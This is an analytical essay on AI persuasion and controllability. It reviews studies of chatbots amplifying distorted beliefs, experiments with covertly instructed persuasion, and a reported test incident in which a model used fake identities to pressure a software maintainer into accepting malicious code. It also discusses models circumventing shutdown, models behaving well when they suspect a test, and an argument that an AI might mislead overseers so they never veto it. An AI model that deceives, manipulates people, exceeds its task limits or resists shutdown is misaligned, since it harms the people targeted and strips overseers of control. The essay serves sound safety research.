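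Signs of actual harm were less common. In about one conversation in 2,100, people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in about one in 5,600 they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. These rates are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never go back to the chatbot to mention it. At the rate found, about 76,000 of every 100 million daily conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

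People usually brought a suspicion to the conversation, asked Claude whether they were right, and built on it when Claude agreed. Claude seldom invented the false belief, so this looks more like amplification than steering.

The user's approval is a possible target, however. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated, those with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its chatbot only on such ratings might therefore push it towards telling people what they want to hear. The researchers looked for a similar effect in a preference model, the kind of automatic scorer that developers use in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and used the scorer to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. Choosing the best of 32, which amounts to 5 bits of selection,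 did not raise or lower the rate of disempowering answers by much.

The study measures how often conversations look risky, but not how much Claude changed anyone's life, because it can't show what would have happened without Claude. A person who thinks the neighbours are spying on them might have found a friend or an online forum to agree. Among conversations that users rated, the share that were potentially disempowering rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could be because different people were leaving ratings, or because users had become more willing to discuss their troubles.

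### Influence that somebody ordered

When researchers themselves instruct a chatbot to persuade, they can choose at random who talks to it, which gives them a much better estimate of what people would have thought otherwise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare AI with human persuaders. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. More than 4,000 people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

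The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI did better than every group:

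| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat | Additional shift when AI did the persuading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

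Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Users may therefore be unable to protect themselves by rejecting claims that sound false.

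The AI could also change what people did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

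Other experiments confirm that AI is persuasive once people are talking to it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But people in such studies talk to the AI because they are paid to. In Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments, the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long arguing with a chatbot about politics.

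#### Hiding the argument

A company could instead hide its arguments in conversations that people are having anyway. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a chatbot service they built. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the service for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for the next eight weeks.

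One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

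Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The uncertainty range for the 1-point estimate is −1.6 to 3.7, so the real effect could be zero.

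The ordinary chatbot supplies a clear default for comparison. The experiment suggests that hidden political persuasion is difficult through a general-purpose chatbot. The main obstacle was a lack of opportunities to raise the subject. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks basic income had come up with only a third of the people in the hidden group. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested economic questions to ask. This raised the share to 60 per cent by the end, so 40 per cent never saw the subject mentioned.

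A lack of opportunities is only part of the explanation, though. If the instructions had no effect on people who never saw the subject mentioned, then:

average effect on the people who did = 0.034 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

This is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A few passing remarks probably persuade people less than a full argument does.

But the gap between 1 point and 21 may shrink over time. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the effect of the hidden remarks had days or weeks to fade before they measured it. If the open conversation's effect faded as the effects did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of it would be gone within a year.

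Hidden instructions also worked better when the subject was certain to come up. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to give some of them a more positive view. Those people's opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

This matters for the city because planners ask the advice system about housing all the time, so it never has to wait for the subject to come up. It doesn't have to argue, since it can put some sites early in a list and leave others out. An experiment on remarks about basic income can't show how well that works. The experiment also measured opinions, whereas a biased survey list can change where homes go without changing anybody's opinion.

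Results for one policy may not carry over to others. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it, which should make people easier to persuade. They also expected it to come up more often than subjects such as immigration or gun policy. Hidden arguments might have even less effect on people's views of those subjects. But a chatbot could favour its maker's interests on hundreds of subjects at once, and the experiment can't show what many small influences would add up to.

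In the experiment, the chatbot argued for basic income with its opponents and against it with its supporters, so its effects on the electorate as a whole would partly cancel out. A company that wanted the policy would argue for it with everyone. The effect appeared larger among opponents (0.057 standard deviations) than among supporters (0.022), perhaps because arguments in favour were easier for the chatbot to fit in.

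How many people a persuader reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Roughly:

change in the overall vote = share of voters reached × average change among them

If open conversations shifted the vote by 21 points among the people who had them, they would need to reach only about 5 per cent of voters to change the overall result by 1 point. For the same change, hidden arguments with an effect like the one in the experiment would have to be in a chatbot that everyone used.

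Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. This seems right for politics. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users soon noticed. But a planner is much less likely to notice that a list of sites is in a slightly odd order.

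In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use AI, yet there is no evidence that it is persuading people outside experiments. This is a good reason to doubt that AI is already changing opinions on a large scale, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has small effects. Velez and colleagues could barely detect the effect in their study with thousands of participants and a randomly chosen comparison group, and there is usually no such group outside an experiment.

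### Influence that a model chose

In all these persuasion experiments, a person told the AI what to argue for. In July 2026, an AI pressured someone without any such instruction. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real, public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

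The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that developers use to prevent cyber misuse, so the public could not use the model in this form. The challenge was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it appear impossible to the model without going beyond the task's intended limits. Nobody had told the model not to deceive people. But these conditions don't fully explain the behaviour, which sometimes occurred even when the model had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

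AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mythos 5 chose whom to pressure and how, but its final goal came from the challenge AISI had set. The incident shows that a model can decide to influence people to reach a goal that somebody gave it. It is weaker evidence that AI systems have goals of their own.

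The default is unusually easy to establish here. Without the model, no invented people would have contacted the maintainer, and the project would not have contained the malicious code. The maintainer refused, so the code was never added. On Yudkowsky's measure, the model steered the project by zero bits. A measure based only on results can miss a failed attempt that would greatly worry people.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) studied the attempt in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model had been recording its progress in a summary. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue in a simulation. Even with 16 such additions, it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

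The model's answers to direct questions were quite different from its actions. With enough of these additions, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Most of the other models in this experiment showed a similar gap. So asking a model whether it would put improper pressure on someone may be a poor way to find out.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which the aim of finishing the task distorted its view of the evidence. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. The researchers admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect,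 since they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

To find out whether other models would behave similarly, they built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had an approved target but could also attack outsiders. They then counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
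| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These figures cover attacks in general, including any that didn't involve trying to influence someone. Comparing models under the same conditions shows that a capable model doesn't have to behave this way, but it doesn't show how any of them would treat a planner or a councillor.

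The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because these models were also more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of its runs its reasoning included the claim that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might have acted differently if it had thought they were real.

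The models also differed in why they didn't go through with an attack. Opus 5's reasoning mostly referred to the harm or the limits of the task. Mythos 5 was usually stopped by a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an email account. A model that stops only at practical obstacles will probably go further as it gets better at overcoming them.

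## How far people can limit or counter the pressure

People would rather rely on deliberate limits than on an AI running into practical obstacles. *Controllability* is the degree to which people can set, correct or stop what an AI steers towards. The company behind the city's advice system might be able to choose the ranking before selling the product, change it years later when residents complain about the tower blocks, or cap the pressure so that even a bad ranking moves few homes.

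Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. A company that chose its ranking carefully but then lost the ability to edit it would be stuck with any mistake. A company that could only cap the pressure would have a system that did little harm but also little good. Training doesn't reliably give an AI the intended target, so it matters a lot that people can correct the target later and cap the pressure until then.

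### What a regulator needs

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of the study of control in machines and animals, published his law of requisite variety. It says that a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to cancel:

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose the advice system can skew the year's housing plans in eight ways, and each needs a different remedy. A council with all eight remedies can bring the city to the same result every time, but with only two it will see at least four different results. Measured in bits, the disturbance has 3 bits of variety and the council's response has 1, so at least 2 bits remain in the results.

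Ashby's law of requisite variety assumes that any one response turns different disturbances into different outcomes. A council that rejects every plan breaks this assumption, because it gets no new homes whatever the system does. People therefore don't need a variety of responses if the one they use is blunt enough, but this also rejects good plans.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related limit in 2000, using entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a system's state is. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a controller that acts blindly with one that looks first:

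reduction in uncertainty after looking ≤ greatest reduction without looking + information gained by looking

Suppose a set of railway points is equally likely to be set left or right, and a signaller can only flip them or leave them alone. Without seeing the points, the signaller can't make their position any more predictable. Seeing them provides 1 bit of information, which lets the signaller flip them only when they are set right, so they always end up set left. This removes 1 bit of uncertainty, the most the law allows. If fog makes the signaller misread the points 11% of the time, looking provides only about half a bit of information, and about half a bit of uncertainty remains.

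If the signaller had a different lever that forced the points left from either position, they could remove the whole bit without looking, which is the blunt response again.

Some systems also constantly create new uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd show that in a chaotic system, where small differences grow quickly, a controller must keep measuring to stop its uncertainty from growing, unless it has a blunt response that works without measurement. If the differences double every month, the controller needs at least 1 bit of new information a month. The same would hold for people trying to correct an AI whose effects spread faster than they can follow.

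### Predictable is not the same as preferred

A signaller who sends every train the wrong way removes as much uncertainty about where the trains will go as one who sends them all the right way. Touchette and Lloyd consider limiting entropy necessary for control, but accept that it is not sufficient. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), later work extended their result from entropy to a wider class of cost functions.

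John Wentworth asked whether an agent that observes one more bit can perform at most one more bit of optimisation, which is closer to the question that matters for steering. He measured optimisation by how many different outcomes the agent could bring about on request. The limit holds in the railway points example, but not in general.

Suppose the city's planning software accepts any zoning map from anyone who enters a 50-bit password, and otherwise leaves the map blank. A map takes a million bits to describe. An AI without the password has about one chance in 10^15 of guessing it, so it has almost no influence over the map. Once it learns those 50 bits, it can install any map it likes, which gives it about a million bits of choice. Entropy would not capture this change, because someone who knows what the AI wants can predict the map almost perfectly in both cases, given that it stays blank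 without the password.

People can't cap how much an AI steers the world just by limiting the amount of information it receives, because a small amount of information can have a large effect. A password gives control only where somebody has built software that obeys it, and most of the world doesn't work that way. But a modern city contains many administrator accounts and delegated signatures, and scientific knowledge can have a similar effect. For example, a chemist who learns which catalyst makes ammonia can help feed millions of people.

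### Who moves last

Comparing people with an AI by subtracting their bits of pressure can mislead. If the advice system finds the plan it ranks highest out of a million, it has exerted about 20 bits of pressure. A council that can only approve or cancel the plan has 1 bit, so subtraction would put the AI 19 bits ahead.

But if the council moves last and succeeds in cancelling the plan, the 20 bits have no effect. If the homes are already built, the council's 1-bit vote comes too late to stop them. The result therefore depends on the order of moves and on what each side can undo, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

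Even when an off switch works, it only lets the council refuse the system's plan, not choose a better one. Cancelling the plan leaves the city with whatever would have happened without it, which may be worse if the council no longer employs anyone who can plan. And if the system can submit a slightly different plan next month, the council doesn't have the final say.

People also have to use the switch:

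chance the plan goes ahead = 1 − (chance that people notice × chance that they then decide to cancel × chance that cancelling works)

If each chance is 90 per cent, the plan still goes ahead 27 per cent of the time. An AI that steered towards the plan could make people less likely to notice or object, which would work just as well as breaking the switch.

### Is control impossible in principle?

Some writers argue that nobody could control a sufficiently advanced AI. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) bases its argument on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem for every program and input.

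No checker can always tell whether a program would harm people. Suppose one could. For any program, someone could write a new one that first runs the original and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if the original stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on a program being intelligent, so it applies equally to word processors. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without any such guarantee and are safe for practical purposes, but they doubt the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

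The theorem also rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues require the controller to stop every harmful program *and* allow every harmless one. A more cautious checker could answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and people could run only the programs it labelled safe. This would block every harmful program but also some harmless ones, and the proof doesn't show how many. If it blocked every useful program, the theorem's defenders would have a valid objection, but it would be based on the AI systems people build rather than on all possible programs.

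One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples supports this reply, because it shows that a problem can be undecidable in general and still have an answer in a particular case. Busy beavers are small abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them at every size, and Alfonseca and colleagues reported that nobody had worked out whether about 40 machines with only five states ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the question for every five-state machine.

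Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal checking works only for very restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, while a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. This is a serious practical objection, because nobody can currently prove much about a large language model. But it is a claim about how hard the problem is, and the halting problem gives it no extra support.

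In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, perhaps one that a hacker has altered, will ever escape human correction. He then argues that people can efficiently check its behaviour over a limited number of steps. But checks that rely on running the agent many times will miss rare failures. An agent that misbehaves in one run in a million would pass a thousand tests 99.9 per cent of the time. A limited check could also miss the harm in the city, which might take ten years to appear.

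*On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argues more broadly that people can't fully control advanced AI. One of his arguments is that an AI that takes every order literally can't follow an order to disobey. This shows that no machine can carry out every possible order, but the same is true of a thermostat, so this limit isn't by itself a reason to worry about advanced AI.

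Full control is a demanding standard. People don't fully control aeroplanes or companies either, and they manage by catching most errors and recovering from the rest. Yampolskiy's conclusion is more worrying if a single error could be impossible to recover from, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect with a superintelligence. Even a high degree of control might then not be enough.

### Choosing from the better ordinary actions

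If people can't be sure of the target, they can try to limit how hard the AI pushes towards it. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a *quantiliser* for this purpose. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, the designers begin with a distribution of ordinary actions, for example the housing plans that human planners tend to propose. The quantiliser ranks these by how well they meet its target, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random.

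This gives a simple guarantee:

chance of an action under the quantiliser ≤ chance of it under ordinary planning ÷ q

The same limit applies to the outcomes of those actions, so none becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If q is one in a thousand, the cap is a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. If one ordinary proposal in a million would flood a district, the quantiliser would choose such a proposal at most one time in a thousand, even if its ranking strongly favoured floods.

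*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. You will probably pick a good apple even if you don't know which one is rotten.

A quantiliser can also do better than an optimiser when the score is unreliable. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans gained the council less than 0.01 standard deviations of real value. Choosing at random from the top tenth would gain about 0.33.

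Developers already do something similar when they have a model write eight answers and keep the best, since this makes no answer more than eight times as likely as before. More often, they penalise a model's average drift from its original behaviour. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out exactly how much reward a model can gain from a given amount of drift. But a limit on the average, unlike a quantiliser's limit on each action, lets a very rare action become enormously more likely, which is why the penalty fails when errors are heavy-tailed.

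However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the ordinary actions. If one human proposal in a hundred is corrupt, and corrupt proposals score highest, a quantiliser that samples from the top hundredth could choose a corrupt one every time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that reducing the pressure doesn't repair an unreliable reward signal.

Repetition causes another problem, which MIRI acknowledges. The cap applies to each choice separately, so the factors multiply over repeated choices. With q at one half, each answer gets only 1 bit of pressure, but twenty answers together can get 20 bits, which is enough to make some overall pattern about a million times more likely. The city's advice system gives thousands of answers. To cap its effect on the housing map, the designers would have to apply the limit to the whole ten-year history. They would again need the default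 distribution, which in this case is how likely each history was without the system.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that quantilisation gives the best available guarantee if the score may badly overrate an action but can't underrate it by more than a fixed amount. If the score can underrate actions without limit, imitating people or simply optimising gives a better guarantee.

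Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks. In one, the program controlled a hopping robot and was rewarded for leaning forward, although the real aim was to move ahead and stay upright. An ordinary optimiser leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers outperformed the optimiser on all three tasks. On the robot task, the strictest quantiliser, which learned from the top hundredth of human attempts, also clearly outperformed simple imitation of human players. But on the other two tasks, including the only one where the guarantee applied, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

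These were small experiments from 2019, and the idea has had little practical use since. One commenter on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought says that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

### Penalties for side effects

Another way to cap the pressure is to let an AI pursue its target but charge it for changing anything else. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein worked on such *impact measures* in 2017. Alexander Turner and colleagues later developed one called attainable utility preservation, which looks at how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals:

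score = progress on the task − weight × average change in ability to achieve other goals

An action that greatly changes the agent's ability to achieve many unrelated goals probably also affects something people care about, even if nobody thought to list it.

Suppose the advice system can recommend new bus times, which would save commuters 2 minutes and change its other abilities by 0.1. It can instead recommend a forty-year contract that lets it allocate all the land near the stations, which would save 5 minutes and change its other abilities by 3. Each option's score is the minutes saved minus the change in abilities multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 2, the bus times score 1.8 and the contract scores −1. With a weight of one half, the bus times score 1.95 and the contract scores 3.5. The weight the designers choose determines whether the system seeks control of the land. *Calibrating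 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the system runs, and gives formal guarantees about how often the system will break a limit.

Impact measures need a baseline, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this is often a world in which the agent does nothing. That is reasonable for a new system, but if a city has relied on a system for ten years, planning might halt if the system did nothing, which would be a very large impact.

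The penalty can also miss the steering that makes the advice system worrying. Moving one site a little higher on one survey list changes almost nothing, so the penalty on each answer would be close to zero even if thousands of answers together rebuilt the city. The designers would have to base the penalty on the combined effect of the system's answers.

Impact is also difficult to measure outside a laboratory. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) notes that existing measures work only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because they require someone to observe the state of the environment.

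*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) took a simpler approach and penalised one specific harm in an experiment with language models. Its AI agents worked for different teams and did one another favours, some of which damaged the work of a team that wasn't present. The penalty reduced the harmful share of these risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also made the agents less helpful, granting 70.5 per cent of requests instead of 77.5. Telling agents exactly which piece of code had broken another team's work seemed to help them keep granting favours in safer ways. But the researchers knew which harm to look for, whereas general impact measures are meant to catch harms that nobody has thought of.

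### An AI that accepts correction

A cap limits the damage while the target is wrong, but people still have to correct the target. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with such corrections. Thorstad (2026) lists their conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible AI tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

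One idea is to keep the AI uncertain about what people want. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the residents and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 2. If it first lets the residents decide, and they know which is true, they will cancel the plan if it is bad, so the expected value is 6. The AI therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this "off-switch game" in 2017.

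The AI loses this reason to consult people once it is certain of the plan's value. If it is sure that the plan is worth 10, consulting the residents can only lose value, because they might cancel it by mistake. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the reason also depends on the AI already pursuing people's interests, which is an unsolved problem. It proposes a method, based on the AI's own predictions, for getting an AI with any goal to accept updates.

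Nayebi builds correction directly into the agent's goals. He first proves that no single reward can make an agent meet all the conditions in every environment where it can tamper with its own reward and some disasters earn a high reward. He then replaces the single reward with five goals in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The fourth goal uses a version of Turner's impact measure. He caps the task's value so that no success at it can outweigh disobedience.

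For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an agent is always to wait for approval. His result for longer sequences is much weaker than it looks. It requires the safety margins to exceed a quantity that grows as the agent cares more about the future. The smallest margin is less than a quarter of the total of the agent's weights, so the requirement implies:

1/4 > 2γ ÷ (1 − γ), and therefore γ < 1/9

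Here γ is the value of a reward at the next step compared with the same reward now. The theorem covers only an agent that discounts the next step by almost 90 per cent. Such an agent would be useless for planning a city. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm, since it may obey people who make bad decisions.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes giving the agent no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, so that it has nothing to gain by avoiding shutdown. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way in grid worlds where they collected coins and could press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to choose between the game lengths almost at random, and to do nearly as well as possible within each.

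Thorstad objects that agents are much less useful if they don't care how long a game lasts. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long one offers 100. An agent that doesn't care about length plays the long game only half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. This loss would matter to a city that wanted a system to see a ten-year project through.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is severe enough to justify such a drawback. A request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, so an AI that cares at all about people's wishes should respond to it. He compares such an AI to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when he asks.

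In tests, instructions to allow shutdown have reduced models' resistance to it, but unevenly. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Instructions to allow it cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested.

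These results suggest that much of the resistance came from models trying to finish their assigned task, and that clear instructions usually work. Thorstad is right that a maths quiz is weak evidence about situations where a catastrophe is at stake, but for the same reason the models' obedience is only limited reassurance. All of these models are also more than a year old.

### A veto nobody uses

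An AI could be willing to accept any shutdown request and still make sure that nobody made one. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a benevolent system might have a reason to do this. If its goal is human welfare, killing people would defeat that goal, but it could make them less likely to overrule it without hurting anyone. People would still have a veto, but they wouldn't use it.

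His argument depends on how few people hold the veto. Suppose the city has a million residents and ten councillors, and the AI gives everyone's welfare equal weight. Even if misleading the councillors ruined their lives entirely, the city's total welfare would fall by only 0.001 per cent, so any plan that raised it by more than that would justify misleading them. Concern for the councillors as individuals therefore gives them almost no protection in their role as overseers.

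Clark assumes that the AI is certain of its goal and its own competence, and he accepts that people disagree about how many systems are like this. An AI that thought the councillors might catch its mistakes would have reason to protect their judgement for the sake of all one million residents. The argument also assumes that the AI simply adds up welfare. An AI that regarded deceiving officials as wrong in itself would not make that calculation.

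Soares and colleagues' condition against manipulation is meant to rule out this behaviour, but it is harder to test than obedience to a shutdown command. For example, if a council never cancels a plan, its adviser might be excellent, or it might be leaving awkward objections out of its summaries.

The council can counter some of this pressure without understanding the AI. It could switch the system off for one month each year and have its own planners survey sites and summarise objections. The planners would stay in practice, so a real shutdown would disrupt the city less, and the council could compare their summaries with the system's.
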